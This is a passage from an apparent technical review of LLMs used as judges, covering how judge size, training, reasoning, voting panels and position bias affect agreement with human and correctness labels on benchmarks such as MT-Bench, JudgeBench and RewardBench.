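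For a developer choosing a judge from these results, family and release matter as much as size up to about 10 billion parameters. Between roughly 10 and 70 billion, a larger model from the same family is nearly always worth choosing when there is a reference to mark against, and it adds a few points of agreement when there isn't. Beyond 70 billion, the evidence is limited and mixed. When marking against a reference, Llama 3.1 405B does no better than the 70B version and GPT-oss 120B does no better than the 20B version, but Mixtral 8x22B beats Mixtral 8x7B by 0.059.

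The newest judge in these studies, MiniMax M2.7, was released on March 18, 2026, so the figures don't cover any models released since May 2026. GPT-5.4-mini, released one day earlier, is the weakest of the 21 judges on MT-Bench. Small commercial models have not been closing the gap in agreement with human preferences simply by being newer, at least with reasoning switched off.

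## Why larger judges gain most on questions with a right answer

The 21 judges score similarly on MT-Bench but differ widely on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is right and the other wrong. Norman and colleagues found that kappas spanned 60.4 points on JudgeBench, from 0.271 to 0.875, compared with 13.5 points on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 0.653, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.782 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.875. The ranking also changes, with Llama 3.3 70B falling from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, where its kappa is 0.283, and MiniMax M2.7 rising from seventeenth to fifth.

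Suppose a judge on JudgeBench can tell which answer is right in a share k of the pairs and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, and if the two labels are equally common, its kappa is k. Under these assumptions, Llama 3.3 70B recognises the right answer in about 28% of pairs and Opus 4.6 in about 88%.

### How much of the spread comes from size

Size accounts for only part of these differences. The table gives the kappas of small and large judges from the same company and generation. It includes RewardBench, where nearly half the labels also depend on correctness but many of the pairs are easier.

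| Smaller and larger judge | JudgeBench, smaller | JudgeBench, larger | RewardBench, smaller | RewardBench, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | 0.325 | 0.309 | 0.622 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.466 | 0.487 | 0.795 | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.606 | 0.798 | 0.879 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.578 | 0.603 | 0.817 | 0.830 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.782 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.879 |

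On average, the larger judge's kappa is higher by 0.07 on JudgeBench and by 0.03 on MT-Bench. Size seems to matter more when there is a right answer, but the evidence from these pairs is weak. Nearly all of the JudgeBench lead comes from the GPT-5.4 and Claude pairs. With 350 items, the sampling error of a kappa is about 0.05 for a weak judge and 0.03 for a very strong one, so the other three gaps could be due to chance.

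GPT-4o is at a disadvantage on JudgeBench, which is built from GPT-4o's own unreliable answers. On RewardBench, where it has no such disadvantage, it beats GPT-4o-mini by 0.123. Without the GPT-4o pair, the larger judge leads by an average of 0.09 on JudgeBench and still 0.03 on MT-Bench.

Newer training often makes a bigger difference than size. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 0.149 higher on JudgeBench than the older Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI's full-size models rose from 0.309 (GPT-4o) to 0.487 (GPT-4.1) and 0.606 (GPT-5.4), although GPT-4o's handicap probably exaggerates the first step. Across companies, parameter count predicts agreement poorly. Qwen 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B all have kappas between 0.27 and 0.29, while GPT-oss 120B has 0.687. Reasoning may explain some of that gap. Norman and colleagues list no setting that turned reasoning off for GPT-oss 120B or MiniMax M2.7, and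 both rank much higher on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

### Judging an answer by solving the problem

The leading explanation for these results is that a judge must be able to do the task itself. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on this idea, reasoning that a model that can't reliably answer a question will also struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones. This would explain why newer models, which can solve harder problems, judge better than older models of similar size. It would also explain why a reference solution helps so much.

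*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the link on 11 open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first answered the questions in three test sets: MATH500 (mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice factual questions) and MBPP+ (short programming tasks, checked by running the code). It then judged its own answers against those of seven other models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. It compared each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

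Models that solved more problems were also better judges. The Pearson correlation between task accuracy and judging accuracy was 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+ (1 would be a perfect rising line). These figures are imprecise because there are only 11 models. For MMLU, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9, even if we treat models from the same family as independent.

Chen and colleagues calculate judging accuracy only from pairs in which exactly one answer is right. If both answers are right, a judge can only choose by style, and preferring the clearer one isn't a mistake. If both are wrong, there is no correct verdict. Including these pairs would make the accuracy score depend partly on the judge's preferences.

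However, restricting the test to pairs with exactly one right answer creates a problem when one of the answers is the judge's own. Suppose the other model answers half of the questions correctly and the two models' errors are independent. Among these pairs, the judge's own answer is then right as often as it is across all questions. A judge that always picked its own answer without reading either would have a judging accuracy of 40% if it solved 40% of the questions and 80% if it solved 80%, so judging accuracy would correlate perfectly with solving accuracy.

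This is a real concern, because Chen and colleagues found that their strongest judges usually chose their own answer even when it was wrong. Their finding is still consistent with the explanation, since a judge that solves the problem and picks the answer that matches its solution would do the same. But the correlations don't show whether a judge checks answers or merely favours its own. JudgeBench is better evidence, because GPT-4o is the only judge there that evaluates its own answers.

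### What flat preference scores mean

A simple model shows how far human disagreement limits scores on MT-Bench. Suppose each voter picks the majority's favourite answer in a pair with probability h. Two voters then agree with probability h² + (1 − h)². Human raters agreed on 81% of first-turn MT-Bench comparisons without ties, which gives an h of about 0.89. So even a judge that always identified the majority's favourite would agree with only about 89% of individual votes. The best of the 21 judges reaches 85%.

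This ceiling explains why the strongest judges are so close together, but it doesn't explain why the weakest ones do so well. If a judge identifies the majority's favourite with probability p, it agrees with an individual vote with probability

(1 − h) + p(2h − 1)

On JudgeBench, the judges' accuracy ranges from about 65% to 96%. If p varied as much on MT-Bench, agreement with votes would range from 61% to 87%. The actual range is 79% to 85%, which corresponds to p from about 87% to 95%. By this estimate, noise in the votes hides only about a fifth of the difference between judges. The range is narrow mainly because even the weakest judges can usually tell which answer people will prefer.

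Many MT-Bench pairs are unequal enough to be easy to judge, while JudgeBench pairs are hard by design, so the two benchmarks differ partly in difficulty. RewardBench's pairs are easier than JudgeBench's, and its spread of 28 points falls between those of the other two. Its ranking of the 21 judges is still very similar to JudgeBench's, with a rank correlation of 0.89, while MT-Bench's ranking has a correlation of only about 0.5 with each of the others. Difficulty alone would not produce this pattern, so the kind of label probably matters too.

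Voters mostly agree when one answer is much better and split when the two are close. The estimate above assumes they are equally consistent on every pair, so it puts the ceiling too high. In the extreme case, voters would be unanimous on 62% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, and no judge could expect to agree with more than 81% of votes. The best judges exceed 81%, so the true ceiling is probably between 85% and 89%, and they may already have reached it.

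Larger or newer judges can therefore be better even when scores on MT-Bench are flat. GPT-5.4 has almost the same kappa there as GPT-4.1 but is clearly better at recognising right answers. JudgeBench doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 is also better at predicting taste, because finding an error in a proof is a different skill from guessing which poem people will like. To test how well judges predict taste, researchers would need pairs of similar quality with several votes on each. In the simple model, using the majority of three votes would raise the ceiling from 89% to 97%.

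A better judge can score lower against preference labels, because a judge that detects an error will disagree with raters who missed it. This could happen on MT-Bench, where a quarter of the questions are about mathematics or coding.

### Hard tasks without a reference answer

Even with labels based on correctness, larger judges are not always better. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied judges of tool calling, in which a model must plan which software functions to call from a list to fulfil a request. Five models, from SmolLM3 3B to GPT-5.4, wrote plans for 3,808 tasks, each in an easy, a medium and a hard version. Six judges, ranging from GPT-oss 20B to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the plans.

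The judges gave each plan a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on four points: the choice of functions, their arguments, their order and whether the plan covered the whole request. A program scored the same points by comparing the plan with a verified reference. The match on each point is 1 minus the difference between the judge's score and the program's. Verma and colleagues report that, on hard tasks, all six judges had a match between 77% and 82% when they could not see the reference. They attribute this limit mainly to task difficulty and conclude that a more capable judge cannot overcome it.

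The band is less impressive next to a judge that gives every plan full marks. Such a judge's average match equals the average score the program gave the plans, which Verma and colleagues also list. The table's figure for this baseline is approximate because they may have weighted the tasks slightly differently in the two calculations.

| Model that wrote the plans | Full marks for every plan | Range of the six judges |
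|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% |

The 77–82% range roughly describes the judges' averages across all five models that wrote plans, but it varies by model. For the plans by Llama 3.3 70B, no judge does noticeably better than giving everything full marks would. The prompt is an obvious possible cause, since it told judges without a reference to give full marks by default. Without a reference, pairs of judges gave the same score 92.6% of the time, but their average kappa was only 0.559. Together, these figures imply that about nine in ten scores were identical, presumably full marks, so the judges agree with each other largely because they rarely mark anything down.

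Verma and colleagues tested this explanation with a prompt that made 0.5 the default. The average match rose by 5.6 points for SmolLM3's plans and 4.1 for Llama 3.1 8B's, but by at most 1 point for the other three models. They take the small gains as evidence that difficulty is the main limit when the plans come from a capable model. But the published figures average over all six judges, so we can't tell from them whether the stronger judges outperform the weaker ones under the new prompt.

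Some of the difficulty also comes from the labels. The researchers made tasks harder by rewriting the requests more vaguely, but they kept the same reference plans, although a vague request may allow several good plans. In one example, a model had to check the time and amount of a purchase and then combine the results. It checked the amount first, while the reference checked the time first, so the program gave the order a score of 0.33, even though neither check depended on the other. The judge QwQ-32B gave the order full marks, which seems the better score but counts as an error.

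Size may still have some effect. On SmolLM3's plans, which contain the most errors, GPT-5.4 beats GPT-oss 20B by 4.3 points, far more than sampling error would explain. Verma and colleagues also had a human annotator check the program's scores on 120 hard plans. When the judges could see the reference, GPT-oss 120B matched 79.4% of the human-corrected scores and GPT-oss 20B matched 70.2%. But GPT-5.4 matched only 71.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.0%, so the largest commercial models had no general advantage.

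### When the judge is no better than the model it evaluates

A judge's usefulness also depends on how good it is compared with the model it evaluates. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) consider a developer who wants to measure a model's true score using a limited number of human labels and almost free verdicts from a judge.

Ranking models by a judge's verdicts alone can reverse their true order. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right wherever the judge is right. The models then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong. A model that answers one of these correctly contradicts the judge and loses a point, so the best model gets the lowest score. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, to grade ten leading models. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled,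 though not fully reversed.

A standard correction uses the human labels to estimate the judge's bias. The developer averages the judge's scores over a large set of answers, then adds the average difference between human and judge scores on the smaller set that has both. This gives the right result on average, but the estimate of the bias is itself uncertain. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method using the same data can stretch the human labels by more than a factor of

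1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. They then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The factor is then at most 2. So if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge provides.

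This limit applies even when agreement is high. Suppose a model is right on 90% of questions, and the judge agrees with the true labels 90% of the time, wrongly passing as many answers as it wrongly fails. The correlation between its verdicts and the true labels is 0.44, so 1,000 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are about as informative as 1,250 human labels alone. A judge that passed every answer would also agree 90% of the time, but its verdicts would add no information. If the model were right on 70% of questions and the judge agreed 98% of the time, the same 1,000 labels combined with its verdicts would be as informative as nearly 11,000 alone.

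In practice, the gains were usually below the limit. Dorner and colleagues tried GPT-4, a Claude Sonnet model and Llama 3 70B as judges on MMLU, and the factor stayed below 2 except when the judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as judge on MT-Bench, it stayed below 2 for all six models. But the MT-Bench result is weak evidence of GPT-4's ability, because the true labels there are human votes. If two people agree on 81% of pairs and choose each answer equally often, their votes have a correlation of about 0.62, so replacing GPT-4 with a second human rater would give a factor of only about 1.6.

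A larger judge therefore saves the most human labels when it is clearly better than the model being tested. A developer who grades a small model with a frontier judge may need far fewer labels, but a company testing a model that outperforms every available judge can't expect the same saving. If the judge makes half as many errors as the evaluated model, the limit on the saving from the standard correction rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4. Dorner and colleagues note that the limit may not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge.

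## What training, reasoning and panels can do for a small judge

Developers can improve a small judge's verdicts without making it larger by training it on earlier verdicts, having it write out its reasoning before it decides, or taking a vote among several judges. The gains can match or exceed those from doubling the model's size, so we can learn little about the effect of size by comparing judges that also differ in training or reasoning. But training mostly helps on tasks like those in the training data, reasoning mostly helps when there is something to check, and voting helps less than one would expect from the number of judges.

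### Learning from GPT-4's verdicts

In *JudgeLM*, an early example of a trained judge, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) further trained Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on 100,000 verdicts by GPT-4, which cost about $4,000 to collect. Without a reference answer, the three judges agreed with GPT-4 on 81%, 84% and 89% of about 5,000 new questions, respectively. Some of what the models learned was the answer format, since Vicuna-13B had failed to produce a pair of scores for 77% of the questions before training.

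More training data helped the 7B judge but didn't make up for its smaller size. In a simpler version of the training, increasing the data from 3,500 to 100,000 verdicts raised its agreement with GPT-4 from 76% to 84%, while the 33B judge reached 85% with only 3,500.

With the full data, the 33B judge agreed with GPT-4 on 90% of questions in this version. Zhu and colleagues describe this as better than agreement between humans, which was 82% on MT-Bench. However, the 90% measures how well the judge imitates GPT-4, which supplied its training data, so copying GPT-4's mistakes would raise the figure. The 82% also comes from different questions.

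They ran one text-only test against human labels, on the PandaLM test set. The three sizes agreed with people 65%, 69% and 75% of the time, so the largest beat its teacher, GPT-4, which agreed with them 66% of the time. Untrained models have since caught up with the help of well-chosen prompts. Those tested by Salinas and colleagues reached 67% on the same test set with under 10 billion parameters and 78% with under 32 billion, although the two studies may count ties differently.

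The older trained judges do poorly on unfamiliar material. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested several judges on 4,504 pairs of answers with human preference labels. They edited the answers in most pairs and kept those pairs only if Gemini 2.5 Pro then agreed with the human preference, so the set probably leaves out some of the closest calls. JudgeLM-7B picked the preferred answer in 53% of pairs, barely better than guessing, while Qwen2.5 7B, with no training as a judge, did so in 72%. Some of Qwen's lead comes from the order of the answers, because 1,000 pairs appear to show the preferred answer first and Qwen does much better on those. Without those pairs, JudgeLM scores about 54% and Qwen about 68%. Training doesn't explain all of the remaining gap either, because JudgeLM is built on a much older model.

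Selene 1 Mini can be compared directly with Llama 3.1 8B, the model it was trained from. It beats the original Llama by 18 points on RewardBench and by 4 points on the human-labelled pairs. On JudgeBench, Zhou and colleagues report 25% for Selene and 30% for the original Llama. Chance level is 25%, because the judge must choose the right answer in both orders. The 5-point difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that Selene's training helped it recognise right answers to hard questions.

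*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) argues that a judge trained on one task with one prompt turns into a classifier for that task and loses its ability to generalise. The paper compares two Vicuna models trained on the same data, one that writes its verdict as text and one with a new output layer for a label or score, and finds that they give similar results.

Even a small change in format can hurt a judge's performance. Reference answers usually help, but when Zhu and colleagues gave them to a 7B judge trained without them, its agreement with GPT-4 fell from 76% to 73%. A judge trained with references reached 80%. Mixing both formats in training solved this problem, but developers can only do that for formats they know in advance.

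### Learning from people's verdicts

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used human verdicts for both training and testing. It studied where to put an advertisement in a chatbot's reply. For each of 258 conversations, the researchers placed the same ad before the reply, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared every pair of versions on six points, such as how smoothly the text reads and which version they prefer overall. The ad carried a "sponsored" label in one of the two conditions. Raters could also declare a tie, so random guessing would agree with them 33% of the time.

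Ai and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on four fifths of the conversations with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the verdict people gave and lowers that of the other verdicts. They then compared it on the remaining conversations with eight large models not trained on the task, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Judge | Agreement, ad labelled | Agreement, ad not labelled |
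|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Best of the eight large judges | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority vote of the eight | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3 8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

Training took the small judge from worse than all eight large ones to better than all of them. It gained 10 to 19 points, compared with a 14-point gap between the 0.5- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on Chatbot Arena votes.

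Part of the trained judge's lead comes from learning when people declare a tie. The published breakdown implies that about 17% of the human verdicts on unlabelled ads were ties. The trained judge matched 53% of these and GPT-5.4 only 3%. Where people preferred one version, GPT-5.4 agreed with them 60% of the time and the trained judge 56%. A prompt that told GPT-5.4 how often people declare ties might close much of the gap. But ties don't explain the whole lead. Gemini 3.1 Pro declares ties more often than GPT-5.4, yet it agreed with people less often than the trained judge did, both on ties and on clear preferences.

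The large judges also differed from the human raters on where the ad should go. Seven of the eight favored the end of the reply in both conditions, whereas people preferred an unlabeled ad late in the reply rather than at the end. A judge can learn which position readers find least annoying from a few thousand human verdicts, but not from reasoning ability alone. Ai and colleagues do not claim that their 8B model is a better judge in general. It was tested on new conversations, but with the same task and four ad positions as in training.

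### Written verdicts and numerical scores

Zhou and colleagues trained two kinds of judge. The kind they call generative writes its verdict as text, as most of the judges discussed so far do. A discriminative judge scores each answer, as a reward model does, and the answer with the higher score wins. Both kinds learned from ordinary preference pairs and from extra rejected answers that GPT-4o wrote to be wrong but attractive, for example by sounding confident or citing authorities. Reinforcement learning rewarded the generative judges for each verdict that matched the label, while the discriminative judges learned to score the preferred answer above all the rejected ones.

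Zhou and colleagues measure bias by comparing verdicts before and after adding a misleading feature to a pair of answers, such as extra length in the worse answer or a claim that most people prefer it. The bias sensitivity rate is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong. Training reduced this rate from 27% to 11% for a generative Qwen2.5 7B judge. Its agreement with people on the unaltered pairs rose only from 71.8% to 72.1%.

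This training carried over better to other benchmarks than the older methods did. On JudgeBench, the same 7B model went from 37% to 50%, and to 53% with ordinary preference pairs alone. Some of that gain may come from more consistent verdicts when the answers swap order, rather than better recognition of right answers. Discriminative judges scored 57% to 61%, but they score each answer separately, so order cannot affect them and random guessing would score 50% instead of 25%. Their higher scores therefore don't show that they are better at finding the right answer.

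Zhou and colleagues then repeated the training on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size for both generative and discriminative judges, on both the original and the altered pairs. As size increased, bias sensitivity fell in the generative judges but stayed low and changed little in the discriminative judges.

The discriminative judges' low bias rates come from their training data, not from a natural resistance to bias. All the models in the scaling test had seen biased examples in training. Without those examples, the discriminative 7B judge had a bias sensitivity of 30% to 33%, higher than the untrained generative one. The scaling test shows that such training works even on very small models.

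The fall in the generative judges is harder to interpret, because bias sensitivity can fall with size even if the underlying bias stays the same. Zhou and colleagues count only verdicts that were correct at first, to separate bias from lack of ability. But a larger judge is probably correct by a wider margin, so the same bias overturns fewer of its verdicts. In the earlier example, a bias of 0.8 makes the worse answer the more probable choice at s = 1 but not at s = 4.

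Comparing judges of equal size and accuracy gives clearer evidence about bias. Two public reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B both choose the human-preferred answer in 83% of pairs, but one has a bias sensitivity of 11% and the other 23%. They seem about equally able to recognise quality, so the difference is probably in the bias itself, and it must come from training because both models are the same size.

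### Reasoning before the verdict

Some models can answer either directly or after a long chain of reasoning, so the effect of reasoning can be tested without changing the model's size. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models both ways on RewardBench, showing each pair of responses in both orders. Overall accuracy in the table is the unweighted average of the benchmark's four categories.

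| Parameters | Overall, direct | Overall, with reasoning | Maths and coding, direct | Maths and coding, with reasoning | Safety, direct | Safety, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 52% | 62% | 52% | 70% | 48% | 48% |
| 1.7 billion | 68% | 78% | 66% | 87% | 72% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 79% | 90% | 77% | 96% | 84% | 88% |

Reasoning adds about 10 points at every size, roughly as much as doubling the parameter count does in this range. The 1.7B judge with reasoning nearly matches the 4B judge without it. Some of the gain comes from weaker position bias, since a judge that always picks the first answer is right in only one of the two answer orders.

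Reasoning seems to help larger judges more. It removes about a fifth of the 0.6B judge's errors, a third of the 1.7B judge's and half of the 4B judge's. Even with reasoning, the smallest judge scores below 50% on safety and on trick instructions, so reasoning doesn't help on those tasks if the model is too weak.

Most of the gain is in maths and coding, where the judge can work through the problem and compare its result with each answer. For safety, a detailed checklist worked better in the two larger models, raising the 4B judge to 95% and the 1.7B judge to 84%. Whether a request should be refused depends on a policy, and a judge can't work out a policy it hasn't been given.

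*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes made judgments worse, in some cases because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. Reasoning is only a partial substitute for size, because it lets a small judge do more computation but can't supply facts the model never learned.

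Zhang and colleagues also looked at how much a developer could gain by always picking the better mode, with or without reasoning, when the two gave different verdicts. This potential gain shrank as the models grew, because the larger judges were already right more often without reasoning. The researchers therefore propose a router, a small program that decides for each pair whether reasoning is worth the extra computation.

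Jayarao and colleagues report that reasoning takes 1.3 to 4.3 times the computation of a direct verdict and call the increase modest, while Zhang and colleagues, who count tokens, call it substantial. The first measure includes reading the prompt, which a judge must do with or without reasoning, so it makes the increase look smaller. Reasoning may also increase running time more than it increases computation, because a model reads its prompt in parallel but writes one token at a time.

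Neither study compares the judges' verdicts with ordinary human votes like those on MT-Bench, so these gains don't show that reasoning makes a judge agree more with people's preferences.

Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing this. They trained one version of Qwen2.5 7B to give its verdict directly and three versions to reason first, each with sample reasoning from a different large model. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning. On the human-labelled pairs, the direct version agreed with people 72.9% of the time and the reasoning versions 72.1% to 75.1%. On RewardBench, the direct version scored 75% and the reasoning versions 79% to 81%. *JudgeLM* reports similar results, though it measured agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people. A 7B judge that explained itself before scoring agreed with GPT-4 on 75.5% of questions, compared with 75.9% for one that scored first.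 So reasoning probably improves agreement on preferences much less than it improves finding right answers.

### Panels and shared errors

A developer can also run several judges and take the majority verdict. Verga and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing a single large judge with a panel of smaller ones. A panel needs no training data, and if its members make different mistakes, the majority verdict can still be right when one member is wrong.

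Suppose three judges are each wrong on 30 of 100 pairs, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same pair, which happens on about 22 pairs. With nine such judges, the majority is wrong on about 10.

Now suppose each judge still makes 30 errors, but 25 of them are on the same 25 pairs, perhaps because all three judges are biased toward long answers, and only the other 5 are independent. The vote removes most of the independent errors but none of the shared ones, so the panel is wrong on about 26 pairs, only 4 fewer than a single judge. A panel of nine such judges would still be wrong on the 25 shared pairs.

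If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that a panel of k is worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In the example with shared errors, ρ is 0.78, so the three judges are worth about 1.2 independent judges. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so adding more judges of the same kind soon adds little.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation is 0.39. This is lower than in the example, but it still makes nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges at that correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Half of these shared errors involved the label "contradiction", which the judges used too often, and voting cannot correct a bias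 that all the judges share.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.21 for ten open models, which makes them worth 3.5 independent judges. Choosing models from different families, changing the prompt style and varying the random seed in training did not remove the shared errors. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, model family made a noticeable difference, but the ten judges were still worth only 3.4 independent ones. Treating ten such votes as independent also makes the 95% interval too narrow. At this correlation, it should be about 1.7 times as wide.

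Asking the same judge several times takes fewer resources than assembling a panel, but it improves accuracy very little. When Jayarao and colleagues ran each of their Qwen3 judges three times and combined the verdicts, overall accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.8 points for three times the computation. Reasoning added 10 points and, on average, used less computation than the three runs.

In the advertising study, the majority vote of eight large judges agreed with people about 1.5 points more often than the average member did, but no more often than the best member. A panel can therefore help a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. A panel of small judges might gain more, because weaker models' errors may overlap less. For this task, though, a developer with several thousand human verdicts would do better to train one small judge than to poll eight large ones.

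## Position bias: mostly weaker in larger judges, with exceptions

Larger judges usually change their verdict less often than smaller ones when two answers swap places. Much of this advantage may come from being unsure less often. But some large judges show more bias than smaller models in the same family, and a judge can be nearly neutral on one task and heavily biased on another.

### Flip rate and net tilt

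To measure position bias, researchers show the judge each pair of answers twice, once in each order. With only one order, they couldn't tell whether a judge that picks the first answer prefers the answer itself or its position.

Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders gives two measures of position bias. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order. The net tilt is |P(first wins) − 0.5|, where P(first wins) is the share of all verdicts, over both orders, that go to the answer shown first. A judge that always picks the first answer has a flip rate of 100% and a net tilt of 0.5.

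A judge can often flip its choice when the order of the answers is swapped and still have no net tilt toward either position. Suppose it compares ten pairs in both orders, giving 20 verdicts. On four pairs it picks the same answer both times, on three it picks whichever answer comes first, and on three whichever comes second. The first position then wins 4 + 6 + 0 = 10 of the 20 verdicts, so the net tilt is zero even though the flip rate is 60%. If all six flips had favoured the first position, it would have won 16 verdicts, for a net tilt of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

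A developer who compares two models over thousands of questions, with the answers in random order, can tolerate verdicts that flip when the answers are swapped, if the flips cancel out. The flip rate matters more to someone who uses each verdict on its own, for example to filter training data.

### Answers of similar quality

Zheng and colleagues ran an early test in 2023, using pairs of similar answers that GPT-3.5 wrote to the same questions. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first position. Claude-v1 favoured it on 75% of pairs and never favoured the second. The sizes of these models aren't public, so the results are better evidence about capability than about size.

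Part of Claude-v1's preference was for the name given to an answer. The prompt called the two answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". When Zheng and colleagues changed these names, Claude-v1 favoured the second position on 29% of pairs and the first on 11%.

Shi, Ma and colleagues later studied the bias more systematically and found, according to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), that it varies with the difference in quality between the answers. This fits the earlier result, where GPT-4 flipped on about a third of pairs from models of similar quality but on almost none from models of very different quality. They also found that GPT-4 tends to favour the first position and ChatGPT the second. Yet GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, almost always leaned toward the first in the test by Zheng and colleagues. The direction seems to depend on the task as well as the judge.

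Some small judges change their verdict on most pairs when the two answers are swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 76% of 1,120 pairs for Llama 3 8B, 44% for Qwen3 4B and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Random guessing would give 50%, so Llama 3 8B must often have chosen by position. Qwen3 4B did better with half as many parameters, but it is more than a year newer.

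### Small and large judges in the 2026 audit

Norman and colleagues studied 21 judges but measured flip rates for only 17 of them. The table gives their MT-Bench results for small and large judges from the same model family and generation.

| Smaller and larger judge | Net tilt, smaller | Net tilt, larger | Flip rate, smaller | Flip rate, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | 0.047 | 0.045 | 12.7% | not measured |
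| GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.050 | 0.053 | not measured | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.083 | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.125 | 0.002 | 12.2% | not measured |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B, none tested | 0.192 | | 18.9% | |

Qwen 3 8B, the smallest judge of known size, has the highest net tilt and the highest flip rate. The two Gemini models also fit the pattern of weaker bias in larger judges, although Pro had a small reasoning budget and Flash had none. In the GPT-5.4 pair, however, the larger judge has a much higher net tilt. DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, has the third-highest net tilt of all 21 judges at 0.094, well above Llama 3.3 70B at 0.057. Two of the four highest net tilts belong to judges in Norman and colleagues' own frontier group, although they write that frontier models have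 systematically lower position bias.

Some of these net tilts look too large, though. If a judge never declares a tie, its net tilt can't exceed half its flip rate, because each flipped pair gives one position at most one verdict more than an even split. Nine of the 17 judges with both measures exceed this limit, including Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2.

Ties are the most likely explanation. A judge that declares a tie on 20% of pairs in both orders, and otherwise treats the two positions alike, picks the first answer only 40% of the time. The formula gives it a net tilt of 0.1, even though it has no position bias and never flips its verdict when the order is swapped. Some of the published net tilts may therefore reflect how often a judge declares ties. That possibility weakens the evidence from Qwen 3 8B and GPT-5.4 equally.

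Flip rates are easier to trust than net tilt, because flips in opposite directions can cancel out in the net figure. On MT-Bench, flip rates range from 3.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.9% for Qwen 3 8B. Judges that agree more with people tend to flip less, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between kappa and flip rate. GPT-5.4 has a slightly lower flip rate than GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro has no published flip rate, so its net tilt of 0.002 could come from flips that cancel out.

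On the harder pairs of JudgeBench, the median flip rate rises from 9% to 17%. The rate rises from 7.7% to 25.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.7% to 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini, but falls from 3.8% to 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 3.5% to 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The tilt-and-sharpness model from the opening section can explain both changes even if a judge's underlying bias stays the same. Llama 3.3 70B usually can't tell which JudgeBench answer is right, while Opus 4.6 probably sees a clearer difference between a right and a wrong answer than between two decent MT-Bench replies. Low flip rates therefore don't prove that strong judges have a weaker preference for one position when two answers are equally good.

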